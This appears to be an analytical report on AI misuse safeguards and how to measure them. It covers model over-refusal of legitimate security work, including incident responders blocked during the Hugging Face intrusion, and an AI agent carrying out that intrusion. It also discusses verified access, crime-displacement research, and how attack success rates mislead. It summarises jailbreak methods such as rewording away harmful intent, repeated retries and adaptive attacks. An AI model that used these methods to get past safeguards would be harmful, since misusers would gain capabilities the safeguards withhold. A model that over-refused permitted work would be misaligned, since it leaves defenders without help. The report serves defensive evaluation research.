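The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But they did more than match keywords. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization.

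All three models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date. The percentages also cover more than outright refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's own figure also includes vague or evasive answers.

Newer models still have this problem. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

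The models in Scale's study refused none of the students' requests to analyze logs, but Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands. A task that models accept in a test can therefore still trigger refusals in a real emergency.

In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that defenders lose time to refusals while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Bianco advises companies to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback. The Hugging Face case supports the point about lost time better than the point about attackers. SANS, a security training organization, reports that the intruder was a pair of OpenAI models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test of hacking ability. The case therefore doesn't show how easily a criminal could get an equally capable model without safeguards.

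Campbell and colleagues go too far in saying that attackers face no such constraints, since Anthropic's models refused nine in ten of one malware developer's openly malicious requests. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and prepare a model they can run themselves.

### Verified users and tiered permissions

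The students could not solve the problem by explaining who they were. The models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these claims, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse such requests because attackers make the same claims, like the one who told Gemini that an attack was part of a security competition. Anyone can type such a claim, so it gives the service little information.

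A verified-access program checks a user's claim outside the conversation, then gives approved users help that others can't get. Anthropic has such a program for security professionals and wants to restrict its most advanced biological help in the same way. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists access control and monitoring among the main safeguards developers apply when they deploy a model.

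Sun and colleagues' simulations give some indirect support for this. When legitimate users kept stable, recognizable identities and attackers arrived under new ones, a simple rule against newcomers stopped every first attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of matching legitimate requests. When everyone arrived under a new identity, the same protection required blocking 17.5%. But even when legitimate users were recognizable, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen, at a 1% limit on wrongful blocking. New identities therefore have to be hard or expensive to get. For example, few people would go through verification sixteen times if it took a week and required a real passport.

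These are reasons to expect verification to help, but they don't measure how well any actual program works. Verification may work better in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can prove it owns the network it wants to test, and a service could limit its help to that network. A biologist can prove where they work, but not that they will use the results for a vaccine. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases appear to have been working scientists, so a program that checked only professional credentials might have approved some of them. Criminals can also take over verified accounts, as the hacktivist did with ordinary accounts using stolen keys. Strict requirements would also shut out some legitimate users, possibly including students like those in Scale's study, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

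Permissions can have more than two levels. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a range from basic registration to full identity checks, with fewer restrictions on help at each step. A service could also explain how to do something while refusing to do it for the user, or give a partial answer. The paper offers these as ideas for future work and doesn't test them.

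Limiting what users can do with answers works even when the service has misjudged the user. If an AI agent can run code only in a closed environment, a harmful program it has helped to assemble can't reach a victim from there. This is the same approach as limiting an agent's powers in case a prompt injection succeeds. The closed environment no longer protects victims once the attacker can copy the code and run it elsewhere. In biology, the attacker still has to make something physical, so companies that produce DNA to order can check what customers are buying. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise stresses measures across society alongside technical safeguards.

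### Judging the request instead of the person

Most users will never verify themselves, but a service still has to decide how to handle their requests. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason better about intent. Better reasoning can help when the conversation contains evidence of intent, but because of the detection limit, it can't help when attackers and legitimate users say the same things.

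Linder and colleagues propose ignoring stated intent and looking at what the answer would do. They give an example in which three leading models refused a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and delete the logs, then complied when only the introduction changed. The actions were identical, so on their view the decision should have been too. They rate each request on five questions:

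- How much of an attack would the answer complete?
- How much harm could that attack do?
- How much expertise would the answer supply?
- How much would it help someone defend a system?
- How often do legitimate users ask for it?

A request to check private code for common flaws is routine for defenders and completes little of an attack. A request to write a program that exploits those flaws completes much more, and a request to find targets and attack them as well completes most of it. The ratings can also separate two requests that sound almost the same and fall in the same category under three standard ways of classifying attacks. Making a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows is a common administrative task, and antivirus software is likely to notice abuse. Doing the equivalent on a certain kind of network device is rarer, takes more expertise and is harder to detect.

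Since identical requests must get identical treatment, one approach is to choose the treatment that does more good overall. If one person in 10,000 who makes a certain request is malicious, answering is worthwhile as long as the harm from helping that person is less than 9,999 times the average benefit to each of the others. Explaining how a well-known piece of malware works probably meets this condition, but giving detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands does not.

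Those numbers are hard to estimate. The framework leaves each company to decide how much risk to accept, and the experts who rated the examples sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill a task required. Linder and colleagues have not automated applying the ratings or measured whether using them would reduce harm. They also acknowledge that an attacker can split a task into pieces that each rate as a minor contribution, so a service would still need to monitor requests together.

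## Do blocked attackers always switch to something else?

Research on crime suggests that blocked attackers don't always switch to something else, although most of the defenses described so far left some who found another way in. Police have heard for decades that locks, street lights and patrols only move crime around. Criminologists have tested that objection by counting crimes before and after a measure, both in the protected place and nearby, and have found less displacement than it implies.

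Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of reforming criminals. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of the more than 200 evaluations checked for displacement or diffusion of benefits, making 574 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

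For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could also compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented, using a displacement quotient:

displacement quotient = change in crime nearby ÷ change in crime in the protected area

Both changes are relative to a similar area without the measure. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected streets, rise from 100 to 110 in the streets around them, and stay at 100 in the comparison area. The quotient is 10 ÷ −40, or −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved to the surrounding streets. A quotient of −1 would mean they all did, and a positive one would mean the surrounding streets benefited too. On average, displacement offset only part of the gain.

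A 2012 update, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, examined 43 studies of measures covering larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

Blocked attackers don't always switch, partly because many offenders aren't very persistent. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Burglars also prefer streets they know, and finding new ones takes time and adds risk. A prevention scheme can even protect neighboring streets, because offenders don't know exactly where it ends and avoid those streets too.

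Attackers can also switch methods when a defense greatly reduces attacks overall. Bowers and colleagues (2004) studied a scheme that put locked gates across the alleys behind houses. Burglars eventually began using front doors more often, but total burglaries still fell substantially.

Most evaluations in these reviews looked for crime moving to nearby streets, which limits how well their results apply to spam filters and AI models. That is the easiest kind of displacement to measure, and they found it 23% of the time. Only 5% of the checks looked for a move to another time, but 36% of those found one. Another 14% looked for a move to another type of target, and 33% of those found one. Forty-nine checks looked for a change of method, the kind of switch that has come up most often so far, but few of those evaluations could measure it reliably. The center also warns that a result "consistent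 with" displacement doesn't prove it, and that the percentages are only a general guide.

### The dispute over metal detectors

The best-known evidence that blocked attackers change methods comes from airports. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that hijackings worldwide, which had exceeded 16 per quarter, immediately fell by almost 11 per quarter and stayed down.

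Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other kinds of terrorist attack, using quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988. The simplest version of their method, called intervention analysis, takes one kind of attack at a time:

attacks this quarter = a + b × attacks last quarter + c × D + chance variation

D is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterward, so c is the immediate change. Because each quarter's attacks also depend on the previous quarter's, the effect builds over time to c ÷ (1 − b). If c were −7 and b were 0.3, hijackings would fall by 7 at first and eventually by 10.

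That equation can't show one kind of attack replacing another. Enders and Sandler therefore used a vector autoregression, which has one equation for each kind of attack. Each equation includes last quarter's numbers for every kind. If terrorists replaced hijackings with kidnappings, c should be negative in the hijacking equation and positive in the kidnapping equation.

The results fit that prediction. Sandler reports 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve planes, and 7 more assassinations per quarter. But attacks on diplomats also fell.

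Enders and Sandler found a similar pattern after the US fortified its embassies in 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected buildings increased. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001), they note that attacks on embassies usually injured nobody. A defense can therefore prevent more attacks than it displaces and still increase the harm if the attackers who switch choose something deadlier.

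The method has trouble separating the effect of the detectors from the effects of other changes at about the same time. D changes once, in early 1973, and any lasting increase in kidnappings after that date will tend to raise its coefficient, whatever the cause. The data include only 20 quarters from before the detectors, and terrorism was growing quickly in those years, from 125 transnational attacks in 1968 to 558 in 1972, according to State Department figures. There was also no comparison group of terrorists who could still board planes without screening.

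Another problem is that the people who stopped hijacking planes may not have been the ones who took up kidnapping. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings and modeled the time between attempts. New attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and put law enforcement at passenger checkpoints. But when they separated hijackings by motive, they found that the policies they studied had significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings.

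Many hijackers of the time wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. Someone who wanted to get to Havana would have had little reason to assassinate a diplomat instead. If these were the people the detectors stopped, something else must explain much of the increase in assassinations. This doesn't refute Enders and Sandler, though. The two teams used different data, and terrorist hijackings may have fallen even if one team found no significant drop.

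Screening may also have prevented hijackings by people who were never screened. Holden (1986), as described by Dugan and colleagues, estimated that each successful hijacking for transportation in the US led to an average of 0.75 more attempts, and each successful one for extortion led to two more. Preventing a successful hijacking would therefore also have prevented some imitations, a form of diffusion of benefits.

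### Adding up the terrorism studies

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with at least moderate rigor. Five of these covered airport security. The table shows the average changes in the number of attacks.

| Findings included | Average change per period | Margin of error (95%) |
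|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All findings | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates ways of preventing crime, rates airport screening as "promising" for reducing hijackings. It reports the second row as an increase of about 6.8 non-hijacking events per unit of time, and the combined effect as not statistically significant.

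The last row is an average of many separate findings, not a sum of attacks, so it doesn't show that terrorists replaced every hijacking with another attack. The average depends partly on how many findings there were of each kind. The same assassination can also count toward two findings, one on assassinations and one on all attacks that killed someone. A "period" is a month in one study and a quarter in the others. Lum and colleagues say they pooled the findings only for illustration.

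The five studies are also not fully independent, because Enders and Sandler worked on three of them and four relied on versions of the same chronology of attacks. CrimeSolutions notes that four used data from 1988 or earlier and that the fifth's data ended in 1996, so none covers the much stricter screening that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors*, tested displacement more directly by studying only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed the detectors. Any displacement should have been easiest to see among these groups because they had lost a method they were known to use. Hsu and Apel found displacement toward some methods, targets and weapons, and diffusion of benefits to others.

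Other studies found less switching. *Unstoppable* (Hsu, 2011), a dissertation that used the same database of terrorist attacks, tested three security measures and found that they worked, in most cases without displacement. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) studied the period after the US tightened security in 2001. The data didn't support an increase in attacks on American targets abroad, which would be expected if terrorists had moved to where security was weaker. However, the database leaves out plots that the authorities stopped before an attack began, so it can miss terrorists who switched and then failed.

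*Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism Policy*, a University of Maryland thesis, examined government action against animal-rights and environmental terrorism in the same way. It found no displacement and some diffusion of benefits.

Together, these studies make it likely that some terrorists switched methods after 1973, but they don't show that blocked terrorists usually switch. The estimate of 12 more hostage incidents per quarter is too uncertain to subtract from the number of hijackings prevented.

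### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment cards offer a clearer test because banks record most fraud as amounts of money. Older cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, so copying the details of one purchase isn't enough to make another. But the chip doesn't stop a criminal from typing a stolen card number into a website, which banks call card-not-present fraud.

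The UK introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. The banking industry's annual figures for fraud losses on UK cards are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The total includes other kinds of fraud, such as the use of stolen cards.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card not present | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 130 | 151 | 505 |
| 2006 | 99 | 213 | 427 |
| 2008 | 170 | 328 | 610 |
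| 2011 | 36 | 221 | 341 |
| 2018 | 16 | 506 | 671 |

In 2008, chips could have looked like a failure, because even counterfeit fraud was higher than before. UK cards still had a magnetic stripe, so criminals could use copies in countries where shops hadn't adopted chips. Fraud in UK shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, while fraud abroad on UK cards rose from £93 million to £208 million. This looks like displacement to other countries, and it offset most of the reduction in UK shops.

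By 2011, counterfeit fraud had fallen 72% below its 2004 level, and total card fraud was down by about a third. Chips weren't the only cause, since more countries had adopted them by then and banks had other new defenses. Card-not-present fraud later more than doubled, and by 2018 it accounted for three-quarters of all losses.

Online shopping would have attracted more fraud even if every card had kept its stripe, so not all of the rise in card-not-present fraud came from criminals switching methods. Between 2000 and 2008, this fraud rose from £73 million to £328 million, while online shopping grew from £3.5 billion to £41.2 billion. Card-not-present fraud therefore fell from about £2.08 to 80 pence per £100 spent online, though the comparison is rough because some of the fraud involved phone or mail orders. Total card fraud also fell relative to card spending, from 12.4 pence per £100 in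 2008 to 8.4 pence in 2018.

Chips nearly eliminated the fraud they were designed to stop, but total losses ended up higher than before, without adjusting for inflation. Some criminals almost certainly moved online because of chips, but we can't tell from these figures how many did so and how many followed shoppers there. A better test would compare the UK with a country that kept using magnetic stripes, such as the US before 2015.

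### When attackers switch and when they quit

Whether an attacker switches or quits depends on how much the alternatives would earn, as in the scammer example earlier. The cases above suggest what makes switching more likely in practice.

The most obvious factor in whether blocked attackers switch is how determined they are. Burglars who give up for the day didn't need to rob that particular house, and a hijacker who wanted a flight to Cuba could do without it. A terrorist group with a long-term cause is more likely to keep looking for another method. Sandler therefore favors policies that reduce terrorists' resources, since a group with less money and fewer members can carry out fewer attacks of every kind.

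Even a determined attacker needs a practical substitute. Card criminals had two good ones, because foreign shops accepted copied stripes and websites asked only for the card's details. Both let criminals keep using their existing skills and contacts. Enders makes a similar point about terrorists in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, saying they will move to "other similar types of attacks" when one type becomes harder to carry out. Hijackers already know how to take hostages and make demands, so switching to kidnapping is easier for them than switching to, say, counterfeiting money.

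Switching also depends on feedback. A card fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment went through. Terrorists get slower feedback, but Sandler notes that news reports let them copy one another's innovations, such as plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid that metal detectors couldn't find.

Automation makes switching easier. A program can try a thousand variations in a few minutes and find out immediately whether many of them worked, and criminals can sell or share the ones that did. The effort and unfamiliarity that discourage burglars hardly slow a program down, which is a good reason not to apply the 26% figure to spam or malware. But automation doesn't make every attacker determined, and many spammers and mass attackers kept using old methods for years, as described earlier.

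People who misuse AI models often have easy substitutes and quick feedback. A refusal appears at once, rewording a request takes almost no effort, and a user can take the same request to another company's model, as the developers of the chikungunya platform did. Switching is much harder when a jailbreak takes an expert hours to find, but only until someone shares the jailbreak. The substitute can also be much worse, as it was for the bird flu researcher who had to rely on weaker models.

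It is much harder to say how determined misusers are. The attackers in companies' reports are often very persistent, but those reports are unlikely to include a person who asks for something harmful out of anger or curiosity and gives up when refused. Such people could be rare or could be most of those refused. The studies of banned Reddit communities suggest that quitting online is common, since many accounts went silent and even the communities that built their own sites became less active. But these findings may not apply to refused requests, because losing a community is different from losing one answer.

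The evidence from crime is also a weak guide here because failed attackers face much worse consequences in the physical world. A hijacker who sets off a metal detector may go to prison, and fear of that deters people who might otherwise try again. A user whose request is refused can usually try again at once and at worst loses an account.

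## When does a lower attack success rate overstate the gain in safety?

Suppose an AI service faces 1,000 attacks a month, of which 900 are conspicuous and 100 look legitimate. Conspicuous attacks succeed 60% of the time and legitimate-looking ones 50%. That makes 540 + 50 = 590 successes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 59%. The company then adds a defense that cuts the success rate of conspicuous attacks to 2% but doesn't affect legitimate-looking ones. When it tests the defense on the old mix of attacks, 18 + 50 = 68 succeed, and the ASR is 6.8%.

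Real attackers may not keep using the old mix of attacks. If half of those using conspicuous attacks switch to legitimate-looking ones, and succeed as often as the people already using them, the attack success rate is 28.4%.

| Case | Conspicuous attempts → successes | Legitimate-looking attempts → successes | ASR | Legitimate-looking share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defense | 900 → 540 | 100 → 50 | 59% | 8.5% |
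| After, old mix | 900 → 18 | 100 → 50 | 6.8% | 73.5% |
| After, half switch | 450 → 9 | 550 → 275 | 28.4% | 96.8% |

The company's test shows successful attacks falling by 88%, when they actually fall by 52%. Both success rates in the test were correct, but the 88% figure would hold only if attackers went on making the same attempts.

This defense reduces the number of successful attacks no matter how many attackers switch, because the attack success rate is a weighted average of 2% and 50% and can't exceed 50%. Total harm can still rise if the average successful attack does more harm than before.

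### How much worse must the remaining attacks be?

Let a conspicuous success do 1 unit of harm and a legitimate-looking one do h units. Total harm is 540 + 50h before the defense and 9 + 275h after half the conspicuous attackers switch. It rises if:

9 + 275h > 540 + 50h

225h > 531

h > 2.36

The defense increases total harm if a successful attack that looks legitimate does more than 2.36 times the harm of a conspicuous one. If it does five times the harm (h = 5), total harm rises by 75%, from 790 to 1,384, even though the attack success rate falls by half.

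The threshold depends heavily on s, the share of attackers who switch. Harm rises when h > 0.04 + 1.16 ÷ s, so the threshold is 11.6 if a tenth of them switch and 1.2 if they all do.

If nobody switches, harm can't rise at any value of h, since the defense prevents 522 successes and causes none. But the ASR can still overstate the gain. At h = 10, harm falls by 50%, from 1,040 to 518, while the ASR falls by 88%.

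The value of h is hard to estimate in practice. In the FBI's 2024 figures, the average loss from business email compromise was about 360 times the average for phishing and spoofing, but someone who sends crude phishing emails may not be able to commit a six-figure invoice fraud. h should reflect what attackers achieve after they switch, not what specialists already achieve. The attacks that get through may also be less harmful than the ones a defense stops, as with the prompt injections that only asked for emoji.

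### Retries and judges

A company can also overstate the gain by measuring success on only one try. Suppose the 2% is the chance that a conspicuous attack works on one try, but real attackers can send the same request 50 times. If the tries are independent, at least one works 64% of the time. Before the defense, that figure was almost 100%, so a persistent attacker's chance of success falls by about a third, even though the single-try rate falls by 97%.

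Tries aren't always independent, though. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. The ASR was about 20% under nearly every setting when they counted one answer per request. But when they counted a request as a success if any of 49 answers succeeded, the ASR was higher under the more random settings, because the successes were spread over more requests. A company that tries each request once can't tell whether an ASR of 2% means that one request in 50 always works or that every request works one time in 50, which is much worse if attackers can retry.

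Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating a request could get harmful answers from a model that had seemed completely safe. Llama 2 refused all 50 of their harmful requests when they asked once. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, and counted it as a success if any answer was judged successful. The attack success rate was 100% by a check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language-model judge. The researchers also read the answers informally and estimated a rate of about 42%. Some answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

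The effect of a judge's mistakes on the ASR follows a simple formula:

measured ASR = true ASR × share of successes recognized + (1 − true ASR) × share of failures counted as successes

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured ASR averages 46% for one and 60% for the other. Comparing one model before and after a defense can go wrong in the same way if the defense changes what successful answers look like.

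Suppose the judge in the running example recognizes 90% of conspicuous successes but only 40% of legitimate-looking ones. After half the attackers switch, the measured ASR is 11.8%, while the true ASR is 28.4%. Judges' mistakes can also hide part of a defense's benefit. If the true ASR is 6.8%, and the judge recognizes every success but counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured ASR is 11.5%.

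Such false successes can be very common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and found that only about 22% were. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers, and sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label. Judges may do better in ordinary use, because this sample left out every answer that the first judge had marked as harmless, including the plain refusals that are easiest to recognize.

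The researchers also corrected each attack's success rate (ASR) for false successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which generates many answers and keeps the worst, had the lowest ASR after the correction. But the correction doesn't add real successes that the judge missed, so the corrected figures could be too low.

Some of the "harmful" requests in tests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A defense that refused all of these would lower the attack success rate mostly by turning away legitimate users.

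### Refusals that the defense didn't cause

A company that puts a filter in front of a model may credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) could tell the two apart because their filter replaced each blocked answer with a fixed sentence. This let them count the filter's blocks exactly and attribute the remaining refusals to the model. They tested one text filter with two open-weight models that also accept images.

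| What the filter could read | Blocked by the filter, out of 100 | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the filter had information that no real attacker would supply. The ASR was 1% in that test, compared with 25–48% when the filter read what the attacker had sent. Compared with no filter, the filter appeared to lower the ASR by 38–59 percentage points in the unrealistic test and by 9–20 points in the realistic one. For another defense, the largest measured benefit shrank from 63 points to 3, and the remaining 3 could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that code published by several research teams makes this mistake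 easy, but they did not find a published result inflated by it.

A filter's share of refusals doesn't show how much harm it prevented, since the model might have refused the same requests without it. But that share matters when a company moves the filter to a different model. A cautious model refused 91 of 100 requests in images, which made the text-only filter in front of it look effective even though the filter had refused none. With a more compliant model, the attack success rate for such requests was 60% without a filter and 59% or 61% with a text-only one. A filter that could read images cut it to 2%.

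In tests on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the lowest attack success rate also refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests, so its low rate came largely from refusing almost everything.

### Tests full of obvious attacks

The choice of attacks in a test can change the measured attack success rate tenfold, even if the defense stays the same. In the running example, the defended system's rate is 2.5% if 1% of the test's attacks look legitimate, 6.8% if 10% do, and 26% if half do.

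Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, are full of obviously harmful ones. Golchin and Wetter had a language model remove the openly harmful wording while trying to preserve the intent. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were also nearly identical to another one in the set, so a model that has learned to refuse one request can get credit for several refusals.

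The direction of this result is more convincing than its size, because the same language model rewrote the requests and judged the answers. It rated almost all the unsafe answers as practical in the real world, even though some of the rewritten requests were set in imaginary worlds.

Golchin and Wetter exaggerate when they say that even unskilled attackers rarely use such open language. The malware developer described earlier made many openly malicious requests, and many spammers never disguised their messages. A test without obvious attacks would therefore also be unrepresentative.

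A test can also leave out attackers who adapt to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They used ample computing power, so the result shows what a well-resourced attacker can do and may not hold for a typical one.

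### When the rate understates the gain

Now suppose all the conspicuous attackers in the example give up instead of switching. Only the 100 legitimate-looking attempts remain, and 50 of them succeed. Successful attacks fall by 92%, from 590 to 50, but the ASR falls only from 59% to 50%.

Deterrence can make the defense look worse. If half the conspicuous attackers quit, 59 of the remaining 550 attempts succeed, an attack success rate of 10.7%. That is higher than the 6.8% rate when nobody quits, even though fewer attacks succeed.

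The attack success rate also leaves out how much effort an attack takes. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two models, experts eventually jailbroke both, so the rate would show no improvement, even though the newer model took them about 40 times as long.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence that such added effort for attackers matters outside tests. It examines AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums, covering almost 98,000 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, with later data up to July 2026. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many began sharing jailbreaks for open models that they could run offline, but these were slower and much less useful.

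Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when people can get around them fairly easily, because the extra work and expense make it harder to run a criminal business on a large scale. They don't think safeguards deter motivated attackers.

One of their examples is a seller who charged $1 per fake nude image in 2023. They think such services show that mainstream tools' safeguards had some effect, since customers were paying for images those tools wouldn't readily make. In early 2026, by contrast, the image generator in X's Grok let untrained users make nonconsensual sexualized images of real people. An attack success rate that counted both the paid service and Grok as successful routes to such images would not reflect the difference in how many people could use them.

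The forum evidence may not reflect what closed, professional groups do, because anyone can join these forums. People with a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Safeguards aren't the only reason novices got little from AI. Even chatbots sold as having no restrictions didn't help them much, because turning the output into working code took expertise.

Attackers who do get an answer may find that it is worse than the model's usual work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss separately from the jailbreak's success rate:

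jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

Models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken as they improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 was more accurate than the older Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak.

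Multiple-choice questions may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on harder work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the same jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, since one strong jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

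If disguise makes attacks less useful, total harm can fall by more than the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose that in the running example, a successful disguised attack does half the harm of a conspicuous one. After half the attackers switch to disguise, the ASR is down by 52% and total harm is down by 74%.

The gain is larger still if unskilled, conspicuous attackers cause most of the harm. If each of their successes does five times as much harm as a legitimate-looking one, they cause 98% of the harm before the defense, and the defense cuts total harm by 88% even after half of them switch. This could be true of harassment or fake sexual images, where someone with no skill and an unrestricted tool can hurt many people, but it is probably not true of invoice fraud.

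### When to trust the aggregate figure

Dividing total harm after the defense by total harm before it shows what else has to hold:

change in harm = change in attempts × change in ASR × change in average harm per success

Each change here is the figure after the defense divided by the figure before. The change in attack success rate therefore matches the gain in safety only if the number of attempts and the average harm per success stay about the same, or if their changes cancel out.

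The company needs to know less to rule out a rise in total harm than to estimate how much harm fell. If no attackers switch to another kind of attack, no new attackers arrive, and no kind of attack succeeds more often or does more damage per success than before, total harm can't rise. The company can conclude this without knowing how much harm each kind of attack does.

The size of the fall in ASR is also more reliable when the defense works about equally well against every kind of attack. Suppose the defense in the example had cut both success rates by nine-tenths, to 6% and 5%. Attackers would then gain little by switching. Even if half of them switched anyway and a successful legitimate-looking attack did five times the harm, total harm would fall by 79%, close to the 91% fall in ASR. Under the same assumptions, the original defense raised total harm by 75%.

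All of this depends on measuring success the same way before and after. The company needs to use requests that really are harmful, allow the same number of tries, and give the defense only the information it would have in real use. It also needs to compare the same model with and without the defense, and check that the false positive rate hasn't jumped. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, because a good average can hide errors that distort the comparison.

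Even a careful measurement of attack success rate can go out of date. A rate based on real traffic is most likely to reflect the gain in safety soon after a company introduces a defense, before attackers have had time to switch to other attacks or give up.

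## How should evaluations track the attacks that remain?

After adding a defense, a company needs to know which attacks still succeed, how much harm they do and how attackers are responding. A single attack success rate (ASR) can't show all of this, but researchers have already developed most of the measurements that would. The steps below combine these measurements into a procedure the company could repeat whenever its defense or its attackers change.

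### 1. Break down the successes

An overall attack success rate (ASR) shows how well a defense works on average but not where it fails. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited the failures of their own defense for AI agents, a harness, which is software around a model that controls what it reads and can block its actions. They ran 210 attacks on each of five models, with and without a harness. With a harness, successful attacks fell from 479 to 105 out of 1,050, while the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell only from 83.1% to 79.8%.

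| What the agent was managing | Successes out of 350, without → with harness | Share of all successes, without → with harness |
|---|---|---|
| Files on a computer | 201 → 57 | 42% → 54% |
| Finances | 129 → 41 | 27% → 39% |
| Telecom customer accounts | 149 → 7 | 31% → 7% |

All but seven of the remaining successful attacks involved files or finances. Both tests used the same attacks, so the mix of successes changed because the defense stopped some kinds of attack more often than others.

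Li and colleagues also sorted the attacks into 53 types of risk. The harness made no difference to three of them: scams aimed at a client, soliciting options trades, and financial fraud through telecom accounts. Together, these three types rose from 4% of successful attacks without the harness to 16% with it. In each, the agent was allowed to do what the attacker asked, such as emailing a particular person, and the harm came from what the message said. The researchers found no check that could separate these attacks from legitimate requests.

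A detailed breakdown leaves few attempts in each group, which makes the success rates uncertain. Options solicitation succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Pooling results makes the groups larger but can hide important differences. For example, 31 of the 57 successes involving files were against one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none were against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

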